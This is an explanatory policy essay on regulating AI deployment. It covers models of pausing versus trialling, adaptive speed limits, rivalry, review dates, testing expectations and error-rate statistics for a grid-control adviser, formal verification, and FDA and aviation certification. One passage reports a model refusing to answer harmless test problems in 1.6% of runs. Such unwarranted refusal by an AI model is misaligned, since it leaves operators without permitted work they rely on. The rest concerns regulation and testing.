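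### Which harms need real use

Gans thought that testing before use suits drugs, buildings and other physical products, which behave much the same in a trial as in the world. It works less well where the harm depends on how people respond. Such testing can check a drug-dosing program's arithmetic, but it is less likely to catch a harm like the apparent loss of skill among Polish endoscopists, which showed up only after they had worked with AI.

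Economic Policy's research summary *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers among the harms that are hard to assess without deployment. It concludes that a pause is worthwhile only if people can learn about the harms during it or are very worried about them. Most of these harms build up gradually and leave time to respond, but a failure in a high-risk domain may not. In nuclear command, for example, the first clear evidence of harm could be a war. If the damage in the hospital example were 100 instead of 4, immediate reversible adoption would be worthwhile only if the probability of harm were below 1.9%.

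Small trials also do poorly in the model, because the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of hospitals taking part. In the worked example, a reversible trial in fewer than about 30% of hospitals would be worse than no trial. Yet *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024) recommended more small-scale experiments in place of a pause. This is good advice if a small trial is more likely to reveal a harm than the model assumes, as it often would be. A careful trial in 1% of hospitals would very probably expose a dosing error that affects one patient in fifty. It might miss an error that affects one in a million, and a trial at one bank could not show how the agents of fifty banks would react to one another.

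In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) model a regulator who can either release an algorithm immediately or run a limited trial first and use the results to decide whether to release or withdraw it. They found that taxing the expected harm could not achieve the best outcome, because developers and regulators disagree about the risks and regulators cannot observe what developers expect.

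### An adjustable speed limit

People usually learn about a technology both by scaling it up and by letting time pass. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a firm that learns in both ways. Detecting some harms requires both, because a side effect may become visible only after people have used a technology widely for some time. In the model, the firm cannot scale back down and may know more than the regulator. It also cares less about the harm than society does, or gains more from success.

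They recommend an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the firm may scale up in each period. The regulator bases the cap on how far it would scale the technology itself, given only its own information, and recalculates it as evidence arrives. The firm may stay below the cap without penalty. For Utah's prescription chatbots, this might mean allowing 1,000 automatic renewals a month at first and 2,000 after three months if pharmacists find few errors. In the model, the technology is irreversible, so bad news can stop the cap from rising but cannot lower it. Utah could lower its cap, so bad news would do less damage there.

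Koh and Sanguanmoo proved that this policy gives society the best guaranteed result, whatever the firm knows and however eager it is. If the firm knows no more than the regulator, the regulator could do no better by running the technology itself. If the firm knows more, it may choose to stay below the cap. A firm that worries less about harm than society does will hold back only for good reason, so society benefits when it does.

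They also proved that, when the technology can take only a finite number of levels, no other policy with the same guarantee gives the regulator a reason to keep its word. If the regulator also charged firms for stopping short of the cap, for example, it would do better to drop the charge once scaling was under way, since a firm that stops early has probably learned something worrying. Firms could foresee this, so the policy would lose its credibility.

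A speed limit has another justification that does not depend on learning. Koh and Sanguanmoo extended the model to include work that makes a dangerous technology safe, such as safety research, vaccines or new laws, assuming that harms are harder to fix at larger scale. This partly answers Gans's objection that people may learn nothing from delay. A water company that has two more years before AI controls its pumps may learn nothing about the AI, but it can still install manual controls.

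The proofs do not determine how high a cap should be. Koh and Sanguanmoo left that for democratic debate, along with who should set it and how to enforce it. The policy protects society only against firms that are too eager to adopt AI. A cap will not lead a hospital to adopt a useful system that it avoids for fear of lawsuits. A regulator that always prepares for the worst case may also give up some benefits under ordinary conditions.

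Koh and Sanguanmoo judged in hindsight that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments was premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and scaling them had taught people a great deal. That is a fair argument for learning by use, but the absence of disaster is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. With Acemoglu and Lensman's numbers, three years without a disaster lower the probability of one only from 20% to 18%.

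### What happens with rivals

Each of these models has one society making one set of choices. Koh and Sanguanmoo add a firm that may disagree with the regulator, but none of the models includes another country that might go ahead even if the first one waits. This is a serious omission because American officials' main argument against delay is rivalry with China.

Rivalry can lead countries to wait as well as to act early. If another country deploys a medical system first and publishes the results, everyone else can learn from them without taking the first year's risk. In the hospital example, a country that watched and then adopted only a safe system would get 0.63, compared with 0.43 for going first, so every country would have some reason to let another go first.

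Weapons are different, because armies hide their failures and falling behind may itself be dangerous. The models at least let us estimate how dangerous it would have to be to justify full adoption. In the hospital example, when nobody can remove the system, full adoption loses 0.38 and waiting for the test is worth 0.225. The harm from falling behind for a year would therefore have to exceed about 0.6, which is more than half of what a safe system would bring in a year. Someone who argues for speed because of China is making a claim about the size of that harm and should be ready to defend it.

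Two AI companies have recently proposed similar limits on AI development. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reported that Anthropic's Dario Amodei had called for a "speed limit" and that OpenAI's Sam Altman wanted limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Altman said the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures grows, so his proposal resembles Koh and Sanguanmoo's adjustable cap. Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quoted Amodei as calling this delay very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

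Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thought that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. A lead of 6 to 12 months is too short for that, so Lifland concluded that countries would probably have to agree to slow down. The problem is less severe for a hospital regulator, because China gains little if an American state takes an extra year to approve a prescribing system.

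### Rules with a review date

Real regulators cannot calculate L or recalculate a cap every month, but they can plan to change their rules. Under *adaptive regulation*, a regulator writes a rule planning to revise it as evidence comes in, often on a fixed schedule. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) recommends this as the default for emerging technologies, because regulators know little about them at first and the technologies keep changing. Regulators can review what a rule achieved, and can also update it in steps at regular intervals.

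The paper treats extreme risks separately, advising regulators to specify the extreme outcomes in advance and to use scenarios to imagine them. Reviews alone would be a poor defence. With Acemoglu and Lensman's numbers, a regulator who saw no disaster in the five years before a review should lower its estimate of the chance that one is coming only from 20% to 16%. If a coming disaster would take 100 years on average to arrive instead of 20, even 20 years without one would lower the estimate only to 17%. These figures assume that the technology's dangers stay the same in kind, but a good record with one AI model may be little evidence about the safety of a more capable successor.

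Companies may also find ways around a rule, or the rule may provoke a backlash. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* therefore recommends preparing to cope with harm as well as trying to prevent it. For a utility, that might mean practising manual operation even if the regulator has banned AI from opening valves.

The main practical objection to acting early is that regulators rarely revise their rules. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026) observes that agreement on rules is hard to reach and that institutions prefer stability, so rules tend to persist even when new evidence suggests they should change. Rules can therefore suffer from lock-in too, and a government that acts early may be stuck with its first rules. The article recommends gathering evidence throughout a rule's life and giving regulators the means to improve how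 they learn.

A review date helps only if missing it has consequences. Suppose a state allows a chatbot to renew prescriptions and plans to review that permission after two years. If the permission continues until officials withdraw it, the company can benefit from producing no evidence. A permission that expires unless officials extend it gives the company a strong reason to produce evidence on time. This is usually the safer arrangement for an action that could kill people, although expiry could disrupt care if patients had come to rely on the service.

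### Building capacity before fixing rules

Winter and Bullock (2026) propose in *Radical Optionality* that governments avoid heavy regulation for now while building the ability to regulate well later. They argue that AI may transform society within ten years and that nobody can yet say which risks it will bring or how best to deal with them. Governments will eventually have to oversee AI because it matters to national security. But hiring experts, setting up secure testing and drafting flexible legal powers takes years, so a government that waits until the dangers are obvious will start too late.

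Their proposals are mostly about what governments know and whom they employ. Companies would report on their most advanced models, and the law would protect employees who warn officials of serious dangers. Governments would pay for more testing, and the United States could keep a reserve of outside experts to call on in an emergency. Winter and Bullock would also let agencies update key definitions. Officials could adjust a regulatory threshold, for example, much faster than legislators could pass a new bill. A Californian bill of 2024 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. The governor vetoed it, and within months the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model. The final training run for its base model apparently cost less than $6 million.

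Winter and Bullock say that governments should spend an almost unlimited amount on shaping AI in high-risk domains, since even a 5% chance of improving the outcome would justify the money. Their account of government hiring makes this less convincing. Private companies can pay AI experts many times a government salary, and government hiring is slow in the United States and the European Union. A larger budget would help with pay, but there may not be enough experts to hire.

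One objection is that officials who acquire new powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock answer that elected politicians can supervise the agencies, and that gathering information is harder to abuse than direct control. They left out wider emergency powers, citing the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as a case in which the government appeared to misuse powers meant for real emergencies.

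They also think governments have a poor record of predicting technology. The United States passed a law on home audio recording in 1992, and personal computers soon made it mostly obsolete. By contrast, Winter and Bullock think the government's hands-off approach to the early internet has worked out fairly well. Bommasani and colleagues, and Pendleton and colleagues, see the internet's weak early security as a reason to act early. Both views can be right, because a broad internet law in 1995 might have done more harm than good, but a rule requiring pumps to verify the source of their commands would have barely burdened the rest of the internet. Acemoglu and Lensman's case for treating sectors differently also supports narrow rules of this kind.

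Better tests make waiting more valuable, as the hospital example showed. Early spending on capacity therefore makes sense even to someone who opposes early restrictions, and most of CNAS's 2024 recommendations were of this kind. The case for acting early rather than waiting is strong for such steps but much weaker for detailed restrictions on use, particularly where hospitals or banks could easily stop using a system and its harm would only be revealed through use.

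Greater government capacity does not ensure that AI can still be removed, though. While officials hire experts, a hospital may cut the staff it would need to work without AI, and the chance of getting stuck may become too high for waiting to be the better choice. Winter and Bullock wrote mainly about the companies that develop the most advanced models, so they say little about this. A sector regulator could require hospitals to keep a tested way of working without their AI. This would cost some money every year, and the rule would be cheapest to introduce while hospitals still employ people who know how to do the work without AI.

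## What can be specified and tested now

A regulator can require a hospital to stay able to work without AI even if nobody knows how the AI will fail. Most other safety requirements depend on knowing more about the possible failures. A test designer has to decide which failures to look for, how to provoke them, and how many trials are needed for finding no failures to be meaningful. Engineers can already test for several kinds of failure, but it is much harder to show that a dangerous one will be rare.

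### Old failures in new models

*AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021), a CSET policy brief, sorts unintended failures into three kinds. A robustness failure is a malfunction caused by unusual or corrupted input. In a specification failure, the system pursues something slightly different from what its designers or operators wanted. In an assurance failure, people cannot adequately monitor or control the system while it runs.

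One example is an invented power company whose software starts and stops generating plants according to expected profits. An engineer at the regional grid operator accidentally puts simulated data into a public feed. The data show a huge surplus of electricity, so the software shuts down several large plants within seconds and causes a blackout. The company then adds a check for implausible data. More than a year later, during a heat wave, the software makes large profits by rapidly changing the output of the turbines. Dozens of them fail because the software's goal doesn't account for wear. The new check could not prevent this, because the incoming data were correct.

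Models have improved greatly since 2021, but all three kinds of failure persist. The best recent evidence on robustness comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), in which Google researchers gave 18 models 544 problems that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The problems came in groups of four close variants. The five best models solved 96% to 98% of the problems on a single try. When a model had to solve all four variants in a group four times each, the five averaged 86% and the best reached 92%.

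These scores do not show how often models fail in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only problems that some model had already failed. People scored 91% on a single try at one problem from each group, but nobody tested whether they would be right sixteen times in a row. The models' errors differed from human ones. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers. These mistakes matter less for software that reads numbers from sensors than for software that reads diagrams. In another 8%, the model answered a familiar version of the question and missed a detail that had changed. An AI adviser on a power grid could similarly suggest the usual remedy for an overload without noticing that a line the remedy depends on is out for repair.

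Specification failures now take subtler forms. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) found that models given a narrow task omit safety-critical signals they would otherwise report. For example, if an operator asks how to relieve an overloaded power line, the model might answer correctly without mentioning that a transformer elsewhere is overheating.

Assurance has perhaps improved the least. Arnold and Toner pointed out that modern AI systems have too many possible inputs to test them all, and that nobody could reliably explain the systems' decisions. *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World*, a New Lines Institute report (Carchidi, 2026), cites Grote, Genin and Sullivan's observation that there is no established theory of how deep learning models generalise. Without one, engineers cannot predict from a model's design how it will behave in situations they have not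 tested.

### Failures that appear only in use

A model that passes every test on its own can still cause an accident once people rely on it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's wrong answer because the machine is usually right. Arnold and Toner imagined New York dispatchers who watch a program send ambulances from all over the city to a few hospitals in Queens and don't intervene, because the program's strange decisions have always worked out before. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* cites a 2012 research review, which found that clinicians also defer to automated advice when it is wrong. Omissions may be even harder to catch, since a doctor who trusts the software has no wrong statement to question.

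Automation bias can cancel the benefit of a better model. In an invented example, an AI adviser makes 1,000 proposals, 20 of them wrong, and wary staff catch 16 of the errors and act on the other four. An improved version makes only 10 wrong proposals, but the staff have come to trust it and catch just three, so they act on seven. A regulator therefore needs to know how the staff and the software perform together.

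People can also trust a machine too little, as when test pilots overrode DARPA's air-combat AI too early. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of research on how people work with AI, describes algorithm aversion, in which people reject a system's advice even after seeing evidence that it outperforms them. Warning staff about automation bias could therefore make their decisions worse if it leads them to ignore good advice.

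In a tightly coupled system, the parts are so closely linked that a fault spreads before anyone can intervene. Power grids are tightly coupled because electricity from a failed line immediately shifts to other lines, which may then overload. In August 2003, alarm software failed at an Ohio utility, and its operators did not realise for more than an hour that they were no longer receiving alarms. Several lines failed in that time. The final cascade took only minutes and left about 50 million people without power. No AI was involved, but operators who depend on an AI adviser could also assume that all is well when the adviser has stopped working.

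Arnold and Toner added that running many copies of one model makes accidents worse, because every copy has the same flaws. Carchidi describes a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 that disabled traffic signals, after which a number of Waymo's self-driving cars stopped in the street with their hazard lights on. So many needed help at once that they appear to have overwhelmed the company's remote operators. A test of one car at one dead signal might have counted stopping as a safe response.

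### A testing expectation for a control room

Grid operators are interested in AI advice. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator, describes systems that give control-room staff recommendations in real time. Suppose a grid company wants to buy an adviser built on a language model. The adviser reads measurements from the grid and, when a line nears its limit, proposes a remedy, such as generating less at one power station and more at another. Staff decide whether to follow the proposal. The company, or its regulator, could write the following testing expectation, with numbers that are only illustrative:

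1. Permitted conditions: Staff may use the adviser in normal operation and after the loss of one major line or generator, which grid companies already plan for. They may not use it to restart the grid after a blackout. It must stop giving advice, and tell staff so, if more than 2% of its measurements are missing. It has no connection to the equipment.
2. Required error rate: A proposal is a harmful error if following it would overload equipment, push voltage out of range or leave the grid unable to survive another single failure. Failing to report such a danger also counts. Harmful errors must occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases.
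3. Test data: The company assembles at least 3,000 different situations from its own records and from simulations of storms, heat waves, broken sensors and false data. The supplier does not see them beforehand. The company reports results for each type of situation separately.
4. Trials with operators: Crews work simulated shifts with and without the adviser, and testers insert some wrong proposals. They record how often crews accept bad advice and reject good advice, and whether crews run the grid more safely with the adviser than without it.
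5. Fallback without AI: Once a month, staff work a shift with the adviser switched off. If they cannot keep the grid within its normal limits, the company must train or hire staff before it resumes using the adviser.
6. Monitoring: The company records the adviser's inputs, its proposals, the model version and what staff decided. It investigates every harmful error, and also investigates if staff begin to approve nearly everything.
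7. Retesting: The supplier must announce any change to the model, its instructions or its settings. The company then repeats the hidden test with some new situations, and repeats the trials with crews if the adviser behaves noticeably differently. A new power station or transmission line also requires a retest.

Testers could score most of a grid agent's proposals without relying on anyone's opinion. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) explains that an agent's proposals must respect voltage limits, equipment heat ratings and the physics of power flow. Engineers already use programs called solvers to calculate these things, and many experimental grid agents run them before answering. Hospitals have no equivalent program to calculate whether a diagnosis is right, so the same expectation would be harder to apply there.

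Monitoring is necessary even if the model never changes, because the grid changes. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency issued with agencies from six other countries, warns that models of industrial processes can drift over time. For example, a model tested before thousands of homes installed solar panels may misjudge demand on a sunny afternoon.

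The retesting rule covers settings because they can matter as much as the choice of model. When Kelly and colleagues switched Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from a high to a low setting for reasoning before each answer, its score on the strict sixteen-run measure fell from 97.5% to 55.1% for mathematical and rule-following problems, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% for vision. A supplier that reduced reasoning to save money could make an adviser much less reliable without replacing the model.

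A buyer also cannot assume that a more powerful model needs less testing. Google's mid-range Gemini 4 Neon scored 86% on the strict measure, against 80% for the flagship Carbon, though the margins of error overlap. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer in 1.6% of runs, although every problem was harmless. At that rate, an adviser asked for 50 proposals a day would refuse almost once a day, so the crew would need to be ready to work without it at any time.

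### How much a clean test record proves

Suppose the adviser makes no harmful errors in n independent trials. If its true error rate is p, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers can reject, at 95% confidence, any error rate that would make a clean record less than 5% likely. The borderline rate satisfies:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p is about 3/n. Therefore, 3,000 trials without an error support an error rate below about 1 in 1,000. The table shows how long collecting enough trials from real use would take at 50 proposals a day.

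| Error rate to rule out | Trials without an error | Time at 50 proposals a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 6 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 2 months |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 20 months |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 164 years |
| 1 in 10 billion | 30 billion | 1.6 million years |

The last row corresponds to a success rate of 99.99999999%. Carchidi quotes a US National Academies report that calls the gap between 95% and this figure "essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone". Few sectors need that rate for every decision, but testing alone could not demonstrate a failure rate of even 1 in a million from real use.

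Simulators can run thousands of trials an hour, but their results apply only to situations that someone thought to simulate. Rare conditions also need their own trials. If 60 of the 3,000 test situations are storms and the system makes no errors in them, the test supports only the claim that its error rate in storms is below about 5%. Arnold and Toner point out that checking a sample may show that a system behaves acceptably on average but gives no confidence about extreme cases.

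Testing a model on new situations provides more evidence than repeating the same ones. In Kelly and colleagues' results, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved 97.9% of the problems at least once in four tries and 97.5% of them all four times. It nearly always succeeded on a given problem or nearly always failed, so repeating problems revealed little. If a company ran a similarly consistent model through 100 grid situations 30 times each, the 3,000 results would provide little more evidence than running each situation once.

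Close variants of a problem are more informative. When one of the 12 best models failed any problem in a group of four variants, it usually failed only one. Success in one situation therefore doesn't guarantee success in a slightly different one, so testers should vary details such as which line is out of service.

A test that tolerates no errors can also reject good systems. An adviser that errs once in 10,000 proposals is ten times better than the expectation requires, yet it would fail a 3,000-trial test about a quarter of the time. A test that allows one error in about 4,750 trials supports the same limit of 1 in 1,000 and would pass this adviser about 92% of the time. But the company has to fix the number of trials in advance, because the calculation doesn't hold if it keeps testing until the results look good.

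Adding a second safeguard is often more practical than running millions of trials. Suppose a solver checks each proposal before staff see it, and testing shows that it misses fewer than 1 in 100 of the harmful ones. Together with an adviser that errs less than once in 1,000 proposals, this gives a combined rate below 1 in 100,000. Testers could establish the two rates separately with about 3,300 trials, whereas testing the combination directly would take about 300,000. (The confidence in the combined figure is closer to 90%, because either estimate could be wrong.)

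This calculation depends on the solver catching the adviser's real errors as often as it catches the ones in the test. If the solver and the adviser use data from the same broken sensor, that one fault can make both of them wrong. A second language model would be a weaker check than a solver, because different models can fail on the same problems. In one group of spatial problems, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, even though they came from three competing companies. An operator with automation bias is not an independent safeguard either, so the company should not multiply by the crew's success rate unless it measured that rate while the crew was using the adviser.

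### Guarantees by proof

Carchidi objects to unsupervised use of machine learning models because their performance isn't guaranteed. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview, a 2024 model, solved 97.8% of standard block-stacking problems but only 24% of those that needed at least 20 steps. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program that follows explicit rules, solved them all. Models have advanced a great deal since then, so these scores are weak evidence of what current ones can do. But where a conventional program can solve a problem exactly, it still makes sense to use it or have it check the AI's answer. Carchidi wants the US government to coordinate $1.5 billion of investment over five years in systems that combine machine learning with explicit rules.

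AI is also reducing the work needed for formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets a written specification for every permitted input. Such a proof removes the need to estimate a failure rate from samples. Formal verification used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). A separate program, the Rocq proof checker, confirmed the proofs.

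Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, explained that an unreliable model can produce reliable proofs because a checker rejects any invalid proof and makes the model try again. This weakens any argument that unreliable models can play no part in safety-critical engineering. It does not refute Carchidi, who objects to models that act unsupervised while a system is running.

The proofs cover 239 points at which test programs enter the libraries, and show that those programs will finish without a crash or memory error on any input under 64 megabytes. They assume a particular type of processor, a model of how the Linux operating system behaves, and a program that does one thing at a time. As EconoTimes noted, the libraries may still have other bugs.

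Specialists in verification give the same warning. In *The proof is in the spec*, a blog post for a company that sells verification, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) wrote that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficulty moves to specifying what to prove and modelling the world the proofs apply to. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is very optimistic about the technique but does not assume that a verified system is correct.

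In the control room, engineers could specify that no command reaches the equipment without an operator's approval, and then try to prove that the software connecting the AI system to the equipment always obeys this rule. They could not specify good advice during a storm as completely. Anthropic's proofs also concern ordinary code, not the behaviour of a neural network. Formal verification is therefore most useful for enforcing limits on an AI system's authority, but it cannot stop a tired operator from approving every command.

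### Requirements that can and cannot wait for better measurement

In 2021 Arnold and Toner wrote that there was no standard way to test real-world AI systems for accident risk, and they proposed a national testbed run by NIST, the US standards agency. Progress since then has been slow. Jesse Dunietz, who works on AI standards at NIST, said in May that the standards community had "barely got our hands around" how to evaluate older predictive systems, which organisations still use widely, while AI agents were already spreading (GovCIO Media, *As Agentic AI Emerges, NIST Rethinks How Standards Keep Up*, 2026).

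Part of the difficulty is that developers and users each hold only some of the necessary knowledge. At the same event, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, said that developers probably know how to measure AI systems better than most organisations that use them, even if developers cannot foresee every use. A grid company knows which storms threaten its lines, but may not know how to design a valid test of a language model.

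Several requirements do not depend on solving this problem, because an inspector can check them without predicting what the model will do. The inspector can check whether an adviser has a connection to the switching equipment, watch a crew work a shift without the adviser, read the logs and see whether the company retested after an update. Rules can therefore already require limits on authority, a working fallback, logging and retesting. These requirements resemble the CISA guidance. SC Media's *CISA issues joint guidance on secure use of AI in OT systems* describes the guidance's closing section as emphasising human decisions, failsafe mechanisms and the detection of anomalies.

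These requirements have drawbacks. Monthly shifts without the adviser take staff time and may be less safe than shifts with it, so a company might run some of them on a simulator. A strict retesting rule could delay an urgent security fix. A sensible rule would let the company install the fix after a short automated test, with the adviser's role reduced until the full retest is complete.

A regulator can also set a modest limit on the error rate, such as 1 in 1,000, where a solver or a similar program can score the answers. Much lower limits will have to wait for a better way to demonstrate compliance than counting trials. A pass mark for automation bias will also have to wait, because trust may build up over months while a trial usually lasts days, and because crews who know that testers are planting bad advice will probably be more alert than usual. As with banks' agents, a trial at one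 company cannot show whether neighbouring grids that use the same model would all try to buy power over the same line.

Experts therefore know enough to write useful requirements for limiting the damage from a failure, but mostly not for proving that failures are extremely rare. A regulator can allow for this by matching an AI system's authority to the error rate that its owner can demonstrate. An error rate of 1 in 1,000 may be acceptable if the system only proposes actions, which a solver and a crew then check. If the same software controlled the equipment directly and made 50 decisions a day, it would make a harmful one about every 20 days.

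Logs from supervised use can gradually provide evidence for giving a system more authority. If the model stayed the same for a year and made about 18,000 proposals without a harmful error, that record would support a harmful-error rate below about 1 in 6,000 under that year's conditions. If the supplier updates the model every month, each version has a record of only about 1,500 proposals, which supports a rate of 1 in 500 at best.

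## Sector regulators and technical standards

A year of clean logs matters more if someone can require them before an AI system gets more authority. Many regulators already have this power. The FDA can keep a medical device off the market, aviation authorities can refuse to certify an aircraft, and bank supervisors can order a bank to correct a faulty system. They need no new AI law to do this, as long as the AI is part of something they already oversee.

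### How advice becomes an obligation

Regulators leave much of the technical detail to standards written by others. In 2011 RTCA, a non-profit body in which manufacturers and officials develop aviation standards, published one for aircraft software called DO-178C. The standard was voluntary, but the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then recognised it as an acceptable way to show that software meets the legal safety requirements. A manufacturer may use another method but has to persuade the FAA that it works as well, so most follow the standard. FAA engineers, or company employees acting on the FAA's behalf, review the work as it proceeds. If the work falls short, the FAA can withhold the certificate that the aircraft needs to enter service. If a regulator adopts a standard but never inspects anyone, companies can claim to comply without doing so.

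Some official guidance has force even though it isn't law. The law firm Knobbe Martens quotes the FDA's reminder that its guidance documents "do not establish legally enforceable responsibilities". But a company that ignores them still has to convince the FDA's reviewers that its device is safe.

### Medicine: approval by comparison

Most medical devices that need FDA review reach the American market through the 510(k) route. *Mapping the genealogy of medical device predicates in the United States* (Pai and Mordaunt, 2021) explains that a company using this route shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" in safety and effectiveness to one already on sale, known as the predicate. According to IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI Medical Device Authorization Pathways*, 1,553 of the 1,614 entries on the FDA's list of AI devices in September 2026 took this route. Another 40 went through De Novo review,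 which is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk, and the other 21 had premarket approval, the strictest route.

The FDA's early decisions shape its later ones. Before the agency authorised LumineticsCore in 2018, the developer tested it on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. The software correctly identified about 87% of those with more than mild eye disease and about 90% of those without it. The FDA used De Novo review, which created a new category for such software and required clinical testing for products in it. When a competitor, EyeArt, applied in 2020, it used LumineticsCore as its predicate and had to meet the same requirements. This lock-in was useful because the first decision set a demanding standard for later products.

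A weak first decision can persist in the same way. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* examined the 155 AI devices that the agency cleared by 510(k) in 2024. Of these, 126 relied on a single predicate. The devices had 141 different main predicates, 91 of which also used AI. New AI devices are therefore often compared with slightly older AI devices, which were probably cleared by comparison too.

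Surgical mesh, a much older product, shows how long these chains can get. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* traced meshes that the FDA cleared between 2013 and 2015. A typical mesh cited one predicate but had 33 ancestors over about seven generations.

Small losses could add up along such a chain. Suppose the FDA accepted any new program whose tumour detection rate was no more than two percentage points below its predicate's. If the first program found 92% of tumours, the one seven generations later might find only 78%. In practice, reviewers consider more than one number and most developers are trying to improve their products, so this is a risk rather than a forecast. The AI chains may also grow quickly. Among predicates that more than one of the 2024 devices used, the median time from clearance to reuse was 1.4 years. At that rate, seven generations would take about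 ten years.

Some comparisons are also quite loose. *The landscape of artificial intelligence-enabled medical devices* found several intensive care products whose predicates were for different conditions, body parts or types of image. *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules*, a review of AI that analyses plaque in the heart's arteries, notes that clearance establishes equivalence to a predicate, not that patients benefit. It cites a finding that high-quality clinical trials supported only 3.2% of authorised AI devices.

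However, a poor clearance would probably affect mostly the later devices that trace back to it, not the whole field, because only 14 of the 141 predicates were used for more than one of the 2024 devices.

### Updating a medical model after clearance

A regulator that has tested one version of a model has to decide which later changes need a fresh review. Companies might leave known faults in place if every fix required one, but without any further review the original test would soon mean little.

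The FDA's solution is the predetermined change control plan, in which a company describes the changes it expects to make to a device, how it will test each one and what could go wrong. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the company can make those changes without asking again. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that Congress gave these plans a legal basis and that the device must remain safe and effective after each change.

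The plan for a program that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays might let the company retrain it every three months on images from new scanners. Each new version would have to find at least 95% of the collapsed lungs in a set of X-rays that the company kept out of training, and do no worse than the current version on any make of scanner. If a version failed, hospitals would keep the old one. Training the program to detect tumours as well would fall outside the plan and require a new submission. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) advised its clients that a company has to carry out the changes exactly as planned.

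This approach is a good template for other sectors because the regulator and the company agree on the limits before either knows what the next version will be like. It would be harder to apply to a device built on another developer's general-purpose model. That developer may update the model for reasons unrelated to the device, so the device maker would need a contract that lets it keep the tested version.

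According to Healthcare Dive, the FDA first suggested predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) in a 2019 discussion paper but did not issue final guidance until December 2024. Eight months later, it replaced that guidance with *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). Companies have also been slow to use the plans. RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* reports that most makers of AI devices had no such plan between 2023 and 2025, which the study called a "missed opportunity". Some of those makers applied before the final guidance existed, so later adoption may be higher.

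The FDA can only refuse products it has the power to regulate. Since 2016, federal law has exempted some software that advises doctors from FDA regulation, as long as the doctors can review the basis for its recommendations themselves. FDA regulation also usually doesn't cover a doctor's use of a general-purpose chatbot to ask about a diagnosis.

### Aviation: evidence about how engineers built the system

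Aviation has the most demanding requirements of the three. Regulators expect the probability of a failure that could destroy an airliner to be around one in a billion per flight hour. Testing alone could not demonstrate this, because a fleet of 10,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would have to fly for a century without such a failure.

Engineers therefore combine testing with backup systems and evidence about how they developed the software. Under DO-178C, they write down what the software must do and trace each part of the code to one of those requirements. For the most critical software, they also show that their tests exercised every decision in the code. This method fails for a neural network because, although engineers can trace the code that runs it, its behaviour comes from millions of learned numbers, and nobody can trace a particular number to a requirement.

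The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed a substitute called learning assurance. Suppose a company wants to certify a camera system that finds the runway for a pilot. It first defines the conditions in which the system will operate, such as daylight, certain types of runway and a minimum visibility. It then has to show that its training images cover those conditions and are correctly labeled. Engineers test the trained model on separate images and estimate how much worse it might do on runways it has never seen. They also have to show that the model still works once installed on the aircraft's computer, which may use less precise arithmetic.

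EASA also classifies AI systems by how they share work with people. At Level 1, AI assists a person. At Level 2, a person and an AI system work as a team, and at Level 3 the AI has much more independence. EASA published its first AI roadmap in 2020 and detailed guidance on Levels 1 and 2 in 2024. In November 2025 it proposed formal specifications, partly to fit the European Union's AI Act, and planned a second proposal to apply them to particular parts of aviation. After more than five years of work, EASA had drafted requirements for AI that helps pilots and engineers but had left Level 3, where AI could replace them, for later.

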